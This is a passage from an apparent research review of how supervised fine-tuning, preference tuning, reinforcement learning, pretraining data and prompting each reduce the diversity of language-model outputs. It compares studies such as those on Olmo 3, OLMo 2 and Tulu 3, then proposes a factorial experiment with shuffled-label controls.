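| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 0.323 | 0.117 | 0.142 |

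Suppressing the reasoning closed 84% of the diversity gap between Think and the base model on TL;DR and 69% on CNN/DailyMail, but only about an eighth of the gap across all tasks. Much of the extra variety in the summaries may be worthless, since suppression also cut the rate at which a judge model preferred Think's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries from 98% to 50%.

The test supports a narrower conclusion than the one Karouzos and colleagues draw. Most of the loss remains on most tasks when the Think models skip their reasoning, so the format isn't the main cause. But these models were trained on examples that contained reasoning, so an empty reasoning block is unfamiliar input, and they may behave differently from a model trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The researchers also measured only final answers, so the Think models may vary more in how they reach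 an answer than in the answer itself.

### How much the data explains

DPO reduced diversity by 4 points in one of the Think and Instruct lineages and by 23 points in the other. If SFT and DPO each had a fixed effect on diversity, the two lineages should have lost similar amounts at each stage. The difference is good evidence against attributing diversity loss to a training method without considering the data it used and the state of the model it was applied to.

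It is harder to say which of those two mattered. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove. They expect DPO to make only small updates when a model's output is already concentrated, because the preferred and rejected answers are then both close to what the model usually writes. The results for individual tasks in the Instruct lineage fit this explanation. On the seven tasks where SFT had left Instruct with at most 53% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed between 2 and 15 points. On seven of the other eight, it removed between 19 and 63 points. On the eighth, GSM8K, diversity rose by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then more than reversed the rise.

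DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's, so Think didn't lose less only because it had less to lose. The two models differed in their DPO data as well as their starting points. Training each model on the other's preference pairs would help separate these effects, but the 13 checkpoints don't include either of the resulting models.

The SFT comparison has a more serious problem, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and Instruct's own SFT stage made the output *more* varied. The successive changes leading to Instruct are therefore −62, +24, −23 and −5, and the −38 in the stage table is the sum of the first two. No checkpoint shows what Instruct's SFT data would have done to the base model directly.

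Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect what happens when developers retrain a collapsed model, but they still think the data's broader sources are the likely cause. However, the two datasets differ in several ways, including which teachers wrote the answers, whether the examples contain reasoning, and what kinds of task they cover, and any of these could have contributed to the recovery. The sources the researchers name for the Instruct data are all OpenAI models, so it's unclear how much broader they are than two teachers from different companies.

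Instruct's starting point also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Because both lineages ended with a little over a third of the base model's diversity, the researchers infer that data affects when diversity disappears but not the final level. Similar results from independent lineages would support this, but these two share the SFT stage at which most of the loss occurred, which may be why they ended up close together.

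Even the 62% loss at Think's SFT stage has no single cause. Two other models wrote the training answers, so the loss combines narrowness copied from those models with any narrowing that fine-tuning would cause regardless of who wrote the answers. The same ambiguity affects the similar answers that Fortier and colleagues found after SFT in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, where the base models may also have been narrow already.

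The changes in diversity during reinforcement learning are small enough that chance could explain them. Think gained 4 points and Instruct lost 5, but each figure comes from one training run. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had room to explore because its diversity was already at its lowest, while Instruct still had diversity to lose. Repeating the runs from the same checkpoints would show whether the difference in direction is real.

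### Why other studies blame other stages

According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) attributed the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step. Later studies of other models have often, but not always, found a larger loss at supervised fine-tuning.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of candidates for the next token at each step. In story writing, the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell by 42.3% at SFT and 20.5% at DPO. The 13-billion-parameter version had its larger drop at DPO, 25.6% compared with 14.9% at SFT, so the stage that appeared more responsible differed between two sizes of the same model family.

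The same paper reports results for checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open RLHF project. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to about 2.17 after either DPO or PPO (a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model). DPO and PPO learn from preferences in quite different ways, but they had nearly the same small effect.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B with their conditional-surprise score, which is high when a base model finds an answer plausible but can't predict it from the other answers. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of the four checkpoints, at a temperature of 1.0. Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so they cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length and dropped prompts with very short answers. The average scores were:

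| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 general requests from AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT coincides with 76% of the total loss on the first set and 63% on the second. This agrees with the branching factor for the same 7B model, although the two measures work very differently. But a change in prompt format may have contributed to the drop at SFT. The base model received the plain prompt, while the later checkpoints received it inside a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's and model's turns begin. Giving the tuned checkpoints the plain prompt as well would show how much the template matters.

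A very different picture comes from Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, which attributes the loss to DPO and not to SFT. Liu used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each. Answers that shared enough two-character sequences went into the same cluster, so a score of 10 means that every answer was distinct and a score of 1 means that they were all alike. Liu compared two series of checkpoints:

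| Series | Base | After SFT | After the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, from Mistral 7B | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, from Llama 3.1 8B | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 (after DPO and RLVR) |

In the Zephyr series, SFT reduced the number of clusters by 0.65 and DPO by 0.62, which gives little reason to blame DPO alone. Liu's argument relies on the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one cluster. That share rose from none of the 200 questions to three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after DPO. In the Tulu 3 series, the number of clusters rose after the preference stage, though RLVR may have contributed. Both developers used DPO with β at 0.1, but with different preference data. Liu reasonably concludes that the effect of preference tuning depends on the recipe, but this also makes it hard to argue that DPO is the general cause of diversity loss.

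Liu also measured the entropy of next-token predictions in the Zephyr series. It fell from 1.175 at the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. By this measure, 70% of the loss occurred during DPO, compared with 49% when diversity was measured by the number of clusters. The checkpoints and questions were the same, so the difference must come from how Liu sampled and measured the output.

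The table below gives the results of the stage studies as percentages of the base model's score. The branching-factor percentages for OLMo 2 are as published. Even if the DPO figures are percentages of the score after SFT, the larger loss still occurs during SFT at 7B and during DPO at 13B.

| Source | Models | Measure | SFT | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Embedding distance | −62 | −4 |
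| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Embedding distance | −38 | −23 |
| *LLM Probability Concentration* | OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42 | −21 |
| *LLM Probability Concentration* | OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −15 | −26 |
| *LLM Probability Concentration* | RLHFlow | Branching factor | −42 | −4 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Conditional surprise, AlpacaEval | −32 | −9 |
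| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Answer clusters | −7 | −7 |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Next-token entropy | −10 | −24 |
| Liu | Tulu 3 8B | Answer clusters | −5 | +3 (with RLVR) |

Some of the variation comes from the measurement scales. With ten samples, a cluster count can't exceed ten, and the base models were already above nine. Two answers also count as fully distinct once their spelling differs enough, even if they make the same point. The count therefore misses any narrowing that leaves the wording varied, the kind Karouzos and colleagues found. This may be why Liu found about nine distinct answers in ten from Tulu 3 after SFT, while Fortier and colleagues found answers already very similar at the same stage of the same pipeline.

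The average branching factor has a different weakness because it depends on answer length. Yang (2026) shows in the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the branching factor declines as an answer proceeds, in both base and tuned models. A training stage that makes answers longer can therefore lower the average even when the model is no more certain at any given position. Researchers can avoid this by comparing answers of equal length, as Khoriaty and colleagues did.

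The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the Instruct lineage of Olmo 3, the stage with the larger loss depends on the prompts:

| Task | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing | −49 | −9 |
| WildBench (difficult requests from real users) | −61 | −2 |
| TruthfulQA | −8 | −48 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what a program does) | −9 | −63 |

A researcher who tested these checkpoints only on stories would attribute the diversity loss to SFT, while one who used TruthfulQA, as Liu did, would attribute it to DPO. Both would have measured the published checkpoints correctly. In the Think lineage, however, TruthfulQA diversity fell by 66 points at SFT and 13 at DPO, so the larger loss on that benchmark doesn't always occur at the preference stage.

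A claim that "SFT causes most of the loss" is therefore incomplete without the model, data, prompts and measure. Substantial losses at SFT are common across these studies, and they occur before any preference tuning of the student itself. Losses at the preference stage range from severe to nonexistent, so no single figure can describe the effect of preference tuning. Each figure also depends on the stage before it. Averaging over different orders of the stages would address this dependence, but it requires models that nobody has trained.

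### When only the first and last checkpoints exist

Many developers publish a base model and a finished chat model but no intermediate checkpoints. Liu's most striking result comes from such a pair, the base and chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 distinct clusters for the base version and 3.58 for the chat version. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one cluster rose from 1% to 28.5%. Both versions had the same architecture and numerical precision, and Liu takes the result as confirmation that alignment caused the collapse in diversity.

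Comparing the base model with the chat model shows that something in post-training narrowed the answers to these questions under these settings. It can't show that preference tuning was the cause, because the two models differ in the chat template, SFT, the teachers that produced the SFT data, any preference stage and any reinforcement learning. Liu acknowledges that Qwen3 has no published SFT-only checkpoint, but argues from the Zephyr and Tulu 3 series that DPO was probably the main contributor.

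That inference is especially doubtful for this model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate post-training process for the family's smaller models, including the 14B. The model first trained on answers written by larger teachers, then learned by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Both phases are distillation, and neither uses preference pairs. Preferences could have influenced the 14B model through its teachers, but the fall from 9.26 to 3.58 is better evidence about distillation than about DPO.

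The size of the narrowing also depends heavily on answer length. Liu's main test stopped every answer after 40 tokens, or about 27 words. On a subset of 50 questions, the chat model averaged 3.02 clusters at that limit, 7.46 at 100 tokens and 8.30 at 200. Liu notes that the clustering method tends to find longer texts less similar, so part of this recovery is an artefact. But a chatbot often opens with the same stock sentence before its answers diverge, and at 40 tokens that opening makes up most of the text being compared. At 200 tokens, all ten answers still fell into one cluster for 8% of the questions, compared with roughly none for the base model. Some narrowing therefore remains, though much less than the main test suggests.

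The number of clusters depends on the clustering method even at a fixed length. Liu also grouped the chat model's answers using classifiers that test whether two answers imply each other. Three classifiers of different sizes produced averages of 4.68 to 5.44 clusters, compared with 3.58 when the answers were grouped by comparing two-character sequences.

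## Whether the base model is a clean starting point

The stage studies mostly express losses as percentages of the base model's score, so an error in that score affects every later figure. The base model is the natural control because it has the finished chatbot's architecture and pretraining but no SFT or preference tuning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and grouped them by meaning. The base model's answers fell into an average of 8.13 groups, compared with 2.58 for the chat model. But a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 and the chat model's at 7.62, so part of the extra variety probably came from bad answers.

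Even apart from quality, a base model can be a misleading baseline for two reasons. Its pretraining text may already contain chatbot output. Its measured diversity also depends on the prompt, because the model answers a request only if an answer is a likely continuation.

### Base models under plain requests

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, make the best-known case that tuning removes variety from the base model. They compared Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's chat versions and with three Tulu 3 versions built on the same base. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models gave answers that were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models' answers, by a chi-squared measure. The tuned models favoured 7, as people do, and Meta's chat models gave it most of the time. But 7 was also the base models'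 most common answer, by a smaller margin, so the bias may have begun in pretraining.

They also tested games that punish predictable players. In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place and an opponent who can see the model's probabilities searches the likeliest one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
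|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models scored highest in every comparison, but they were still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, the score fell about twice as much during DPO as during SFT, while in hide-and-seek it fell more during SFT.

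In a small poetry contest, people judged the 70B base model's poems the most original on all four topics. They did not judge these poems the most pleasant on any topic, and preferred them overall on only one.

The base model's greater token-level randomness doesn't explain why its numbers are more uniform. West and Potts raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, and the tuned models' numbers were still less uniform. The added randomness seems to have mostly produced invalid answers.

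All these tests used plain instructions without examples. The tuned models received them in their chat formats, while the base model received them as ordinary text, sometimes with slightly different wording.

### Similarity after each tuning stage

Fortier and colleagues argue that tuning mostly reveals a convergence that the base model already had. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 Artificial Hivemind queries from checkpoints of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. The average cosine similarity among one model's answers to the same query was:

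| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They call the changes after SFT modest. That is fair for Olmo 3, where DPO removed 13% to 15% of the remaining embedding distance, but in Tulu 3 DPO removed about a third. The same queries tended to produce the most similar answers at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages.

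The comparison leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to give usable answers, so it can't show whether the similarity began before SFT.

### Teaching only a format

To separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no metaphor requests. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]", none of which was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images under study. The model then wrote 100 metaphors per topic.

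The base model tended to use one image for each topic except hope, where its answers were more varied. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. A second format, "Like [image], [topic] is", produced similar but weaker tendencies.

The model can't have learned these pairings from the 30 examples, so this is good evidence that pretraining supplied them. It is weaker evidence about how strongly the model preferred them before fine-tuning, because Claude, itself a tuned chatbot, wrote the 30 metaphors. The researchers asked Claude for creative, non-generic metaphors, but the examples could still have taught the model a chatbot's style along with the format.

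### Adding common and implausible metaphors

The next test added one metaphor for each topic to the same training data. When the added metaphor was the one the model already preferred, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1% to 12%. The test also included food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, and the model adopted none of them.

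These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Fortier and colleagues repeated the test with full fine-tuning. The format-only figures here are the ones implied by the changes they report:

| Topic | Preferred image | Format only | Preferred image added | Food metaphor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
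| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model still never used the food images, but adding them lowered the preferred image's share on every topic. The average fell from 43% to 26%, and with LoRA from 39% to 32%. Differences between training runs may explain some of this, but probably not the 47-point drop for nostalgia. The researchers conclude that more varied SFT data may not directly solve the problem, yet in their results five unusual examples made the model's answers less concentrated.

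For metaphors about time, they also varied how often the added metaphor appeared in the tuning data. One copy was enough to make the model converge on the river metaphor, while the sandwich metaphor took five to seven. SFT can therefore introduce convergence that did not come from pretraining. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, since chatbots converge on many answers that never appear in their tuning data. That is a fair argument about exact copies, but a teacher model that often produces river metaphors could also put them in many stories and essays, and the experiment did not test that kind of repetition.

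It is also unclear how the threshold would change in a larger dataset. Seven copies were about 0.7% of the training examples, and the checkpoint came from the fourteenth pass over the data, so the model had been trained on the sandwich nearly 100 times. A dataset the size of Olmo 3 Think's, with 2.3 million examples, would need about 16,000 copies if the share matters, but a hundred or so exposures might be enough if the number of exposures is what matters.

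### One base model, three prompts

Fortier and colleagues then tested base models directly, with no fine-tuning. They used three prompts:

- **Basic:** "Here is a metaphor about [topic]: [topic] is".
- **Few-shot:** a list of three familiar metaphors, such as love as a battlefield, followed by "[topic] is".
- **Assistant:** the basic prompt preceded by "Sure! Happy to help."

The basic prompt gave the most varied answers. With the few-shot prompt, Llama's metaphors for time formed two tight clusters, rivers and thieves. The assistant prompt produced the most similar answers of all, with these favourites:

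| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models can therefore converge without tuning, though time is again an extreme case. On the other four topics, the most common image's share ranged from 16% to 56%. Some of the apparent variety under the basic prompt is also an artefact of how the images were extracted. Many of those answers did not follow the "[topic] is a [image]" format, so the extraction program sometimes failed to identify the main image.

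The examples in a few-shot prompt strongly affected which metaphors the base model produced. When the examples were familiar metaphors, 82% of the answers about time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. When the examples were less conventional, with comparisons to a library, a garden and a kettle, only 27% of the answers used a river and 2% a thief, and the other 71% used 26 different images. Examples about nature made nature images more common across topics. Three sentences in a prompt can therefore change a base model's measured diversity as much as a training stage might.

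### Whether tuning only reveals convergence

The results support a limited version of the claim that tuning reveals convergence. Base models have strong preferences for some images, and a little fine-tuning or a suitable prompt can bring them out. The results don't support the broader claim that tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, because the sandwich metaphor eventually took hold.

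A model's favourites after tuning are not always the ones it had before. Llama's base model, given the assistant prompt, had the same favourite as the fine-tuned model for time and doubt but not for the other three topics. Nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from light to a compass. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several possible convergences and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. This is plausible, but if any favourite counts as latent once it appears, no result could contradict the theory. A stricter test would be to use the base model to predict the tuned model's favourite before tuning.

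The experiments also cover only one task and five topics, and all the fine-tuning used one 8-billion-parameter model and about 1,000 examples. Commercial SFT datasets can hold millions of examples, and a consistent bias across all of them may have a different effect from one inserted sentence. The fine-tuning experiments didn't include preference tuning, so they can't explain why Tulu 3's answers became so much more similar at DPO.

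### How prompting reconciles the two findings

West and Potts found varied base models and Fortier and colleagues found converging ones, partly because they asked in different ways. A base model has learned from many kinds of document, and a plain request could belong to several of them. If c is the kind of document and y is the answer, then

p(y) = Σ p(c) p(y | c), summed over the kinds of document

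Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to a request for a metaphor about time coming from a list of familiar sayings or from a book of poems. In the list, 80% of the metaphors are rivers and 20% are thieves. In the poems, 20 other images are equally common. The collision probability is 0.68 for the list, 0.05 for the poems, and about 0.18 for the mixture. A prompt that shifts all the probability to the list raises the collision probability from 0.18 to 0.68 without changing any model weights.

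Tuning could have the same effect by making the model treat every request as a request for familiar sayings. *LLM Probability Concentration* proposes a similar mechanism, in which tuning steers a model toward short openings in a chatbot's style, such as "Sure", and these lead to predictable continuations that the base model already had. In Llama 3 70B, tuning cut the effective number of choices for the next token by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Giving a base model a chatbot-style opening also reduced its number of choices.

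Even under this explanation, tuning is responsible for much of the diversity loss in ordinary use. In the example, a plain request gets varied answers from the base model and repetitive ones from the tuned model. By the counterfactual definition, tuning caused that difference, even if it only selected a narrow kind of answer learned in pretraining. The explanation does change the remedy, because a better prompt may bring the other answers back.

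The idea that tuning only selects a style has not been tested on the randomness tasks. If it is right, starting the base model's answer with "Sure! Happy to help." should make the model choose 7 more often and lose more games of hide-and-seek. If the model stays nearly as random as before, tuning must have done more than select a style.

Researchers who use a base model as a control should therefore report its diversity under several prompts, and give the tuned model the same prompts where possible. The large drop in Olmo 3's diversity after SFT might look smaller if the base model were given an assistant prompt.

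### Human text or model text

Tracing a preference to pretraining does not show who wrote the text it was learned from. Base models may converge on rivers and thieves because human writers used these images long before chatbots existed, or because the training data included pages that earlier chatbots wrote. If the preference came from human writing, the base model is a fair control, though it still needs a human baseline. If it came from chatbot text, the base model's narrowness is partly the effect of another model's tuning, and subtracting its score hides that effect.

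Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining corpora in detail, so their results fit both accounts. In a preliminary analysis, how often something appeared in a corpus could not by itself predict convergence. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two models, and they suggested that its pretraining may have included more chatbot-like text. That would support the second account, but Qwen3 differs from the others in many other ways.

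Olmo 3 provides clearer evidence that a base model can be trained on chatbot text. The model released as "base" has already been through midtraining, and Ettinger and colleagues list the data used in that stage. Reasoning written by models including QwQ and Gemini makes up at least 7.5% of the 100 billion tokens, and another 1.1% comes from the SFT data for Tulu 3. An experiment that uses this base model as its control would therefore start with a model already trained on some generated text. The amount is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but it comes late in training, when it may have more influence on how the model answers.

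OLMo 2's midtraining data is similar. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists over 10 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics in the pool its developers sampled from. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o and a Qwen chat model wrote much of this mathematics. Training on mathematics probably has little direct effect on a model's metaphors, but it could teach a base model how chatbots phrase and organize their answers.

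### How much of the web is generated

Chatbot text also reaches pretraining data through the web, and its share of web pages is growing. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, and it was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

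Other estimates differ widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a public web archive, and used a detector called Open Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English, corrected for both detectors' errors and left out very short pages, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged. These differences in method may explain much of the gap. Neither figure is precise enough for a developer to work out how much generated text a corpus contains.

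The share is higher for new writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that, in an analysis by the company Graphite, about half of new English-language articles since early 2025 were written mainly by AI.

The share of generated text on the web when a model's corpus was collected matters more than the share today. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, less than 9% of web pages contained generated or edited text when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the model's training data was older than that. Web contamination is therefore a less likely explanation for Llama's preference for rivers than it would be for a model trained in 2026. Page counts are only a rough guide, though, because developers filter web text and give some sources extra weight.

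### Models trained on older text

The simplest way to get a cleaner control is to use a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002 for this reason, and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which scientists value because it is free of fallout.

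One study gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the continuations with the originals on six dimensions of style. Davinci-002 did very well, especially on a dimension that separates explicit references from those that depend on the situation, where most other models failed. But the base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched the originals most closely overall, and its training data could have included model output. If so, this did not prevent it from imitating human style, although its size may have helped. The study compared average style, so it doesn't show which model's answers to one prompt were more varied.

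An older model that was not trained on chatbot answers could help decide between the two accounts of where convergence comes from. If it also favours rivers and thieves after a list of familiar metaphors, human text is enough to explain the preference. The few-shot prompt is better for this test than "Sure! Happy to help.", because the older model may not associate that phrase with chatbot answers.

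If the older model gives more varied answers, the result will be harder to interpret, because older models are often smaller and less coherent, and incoherent answers also count as varied. It would be fairer to train two new models of the same size, one on web archives from before late 2022 and one on recent archives, with the same filters and amount of text. Topics and websites have also changed since 2022, so the researchers would need to match those as well.

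### Screening a corpus for generated text

Another option is to remove generated text from a recent corpus. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a screen that needs no access to the models that wrote the text. It measures three things: the variety of words, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. It then calculates how far these values are from those of a human reference sample:

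s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in the reference sample and Σ describes how they vary together. A high score suggests generated text.

The false-positive rate, or the share of clean text flagged by mistake, depends heavily on how the threshold is set. Myakala and colleagues set a target of 5%, but a simple threshold gave a rate of 21.1% on encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. Setting the threshold by repeatedly resampling a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains. With a target of 1%, this method gave a rate of at most 2.2%.

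The screen was also tested on text from model families not represented among its scoring models. A randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the family. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the generators were tiny by current standards. Templates produced most of the "human" text in the false-positive test, and none of the generated text came from recursive training. These error rates may not hold for real web pages or for the output of current chatbots.

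Even a good screen would leave some generated text behind. If 24% of a corpus were generated, and the screen removed 80% of that text along with 5% of the human text, about 6% of the remaining text would be generated.

A more basic problem for research on diversity is that the screen removes text partly because it has a small vocabulary and few rare phrases. This could make the next model more varied even if people had written all the removed text. Researchers could check for this by applying the same screen to a corpus from before 2022, then training one model on the screened version and another on a random sample of equal size. Since that corpus contains very little chatbot text, any difference in diversity would come almost entirely from the screening rule.

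### Adding a known amount of generated text

Researchers can avoid having to detect generated text by adding it themselves. They would replace a known share of an older corpus with model output on the same subjects, and train one base model at each share. If the models gave less diverse output to the same prompts as the share rose, the generated text would be the likely cause.

The published Olmo 3 checkpoints allow an easier first test. Researchers could give the metaphor prompts to the model just before and just after midtraining. If a much smaller share of the answers about time used the thief metaphor before midtraining, something in that stage must have strengthened the preference, and the chatbot text would be a likely cause. If the share were already near 85%, the preference must have come from the earlier web text, which might also include pages written by chatbots.

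## An experiment that divides the loss among its causes

The checkpoints developers publish seldom include the comparison models needed to attribute diversity loss to its causes. A researcher can train the missing models in a factorial design, which covers every combination of a few choices. Each choice is a factor, its options are levels, and each trained combination is an arm. This design lets the researcher compare the effect of preference tuning on models that learned from human answers with its effect on models that learned from a teacher model's answers.

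### Factors and contrasts

Three factors cover the causes in question:

- the source of the SFT text, which can be human writers, one teacher model, several teachers, or the model itself
- the preference step, which can be absent, use real labels, or use labels shuffled at random
- the number of rounds, for example one or five

All arms start from the same base model, and the preference arms all use the same pairs of answers. In the arms where the model trains on its own output, the base model first answers the SFT prompts with a few examples to guide it, then trains on those answers. In later rounds, the previous round's finished model generates the answers, and training restarts from the base weights.

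The full design has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 arms, but restarting the weights each round makes nine of them unnecessary. Human writers and outside teachers don't change from round to round, so a fifth round on their text would only repeat the first with a new sample. If the weights carry forward instead, the researcher needs all 24 arms, because each round adds training as well as generated text. The human-text arms measure the effect of the extra training alone.

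Each contrast below subtracts one diversity score from another, with the other factors held equal:

| Cause of loss | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Information in the preference labels | Shuffled labels minus real labels |
| Preference training apart from its labels | No preference step minus shuffled labels |
| Learning from a teacher instead of people | Human text minus one teacher's text |
| Using one teacher instead of several | Several teachers minus one teacher |
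| Recursive training | Own text after one round minus own text after five |

The effect of recursive training on generated text is easiest to isolate without a preference step. With real preference labels, each round's text comes from a model that has already been through preference tuning, so five rounds also pass on the effects of that tuning repeatedly. Comparing the diversity loss from recursive training with and without real labels shows how much the two processes reinforce or duplicate each other.

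The teacher contrast includes any diversity the teacher lost through its own preference tuning, but the teacher-checkpoint test can separate out that loss. Comparing several teachers with one also requires a one-teacher arm for each teacher, because some teachers may produce more varied text than others.

### What shuffled labels control for

To shuffle labels for DPO, the researcher swaps the preferred and rejected answers in each pair with probability one half. The model still trains on the same answers for the same number of steps, but the labels no longer carry any information about preferences. If g is the gap in implied reward between the two answers, the average loss for a pair is

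−½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

This is lowest at g = 0, where the two answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. Any narrowing in this arm must come from something other than preferences. For example, the model may memorize the random labels of a finite dataset, or training on these pairs may change the probabilities of other answers.

In reinforcement learning, the researcher shuffles the rewards among answers to the same prompt. Unlike a control that gives every answer the same reward, this one still produces updates.

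These updates can narrow output even though the rewards mean nothing. PPO and GRPO divide each token's new probability by its probability when the model generated the answer. Once this ratio passes a set limit, clipping stops further updates in that direction. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the limit, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

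Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models on coin-flip rewards. A simple approximation that ignores clipping predicts no change in entropy, but they found that clipping lowered it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit, which applies to rewarded tokens, lowers entropy, and the lower limit, which applies to penalized tokens, raises it. Both effects depend on how pretrained models concentrate probability on a few tokens. If we compared a reward-trained model with an untuned one, we would therefore attribute to the reward a loss that clipping partly caused. Adding an arm with shuffled rewards and the same clipping limits removes most of this error but probably not all, since real rewards may cause clipping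 on different tokens.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows how such a control can change a conclusion. Models trained with weights based on human preferences were worse at predicting human answers than models trained with equal weights. But so were the models in all 40 control runs, which randomly reassigned the weights among answers to the same prompt. The real weights did no more damage than any of the random ones. Without the controls, a researcher might have blamed people's preferences for damage that uneven weighting can cause by itself. The test measured prediction of human text, not diversity.

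Shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between preferred and rejected answers, including differences nobody cared about. If the preferred answers are longer, or always come from a larger model, the difference between training on real and shuffled labels includes the effect of favouring length or that model's style.

### Four arms

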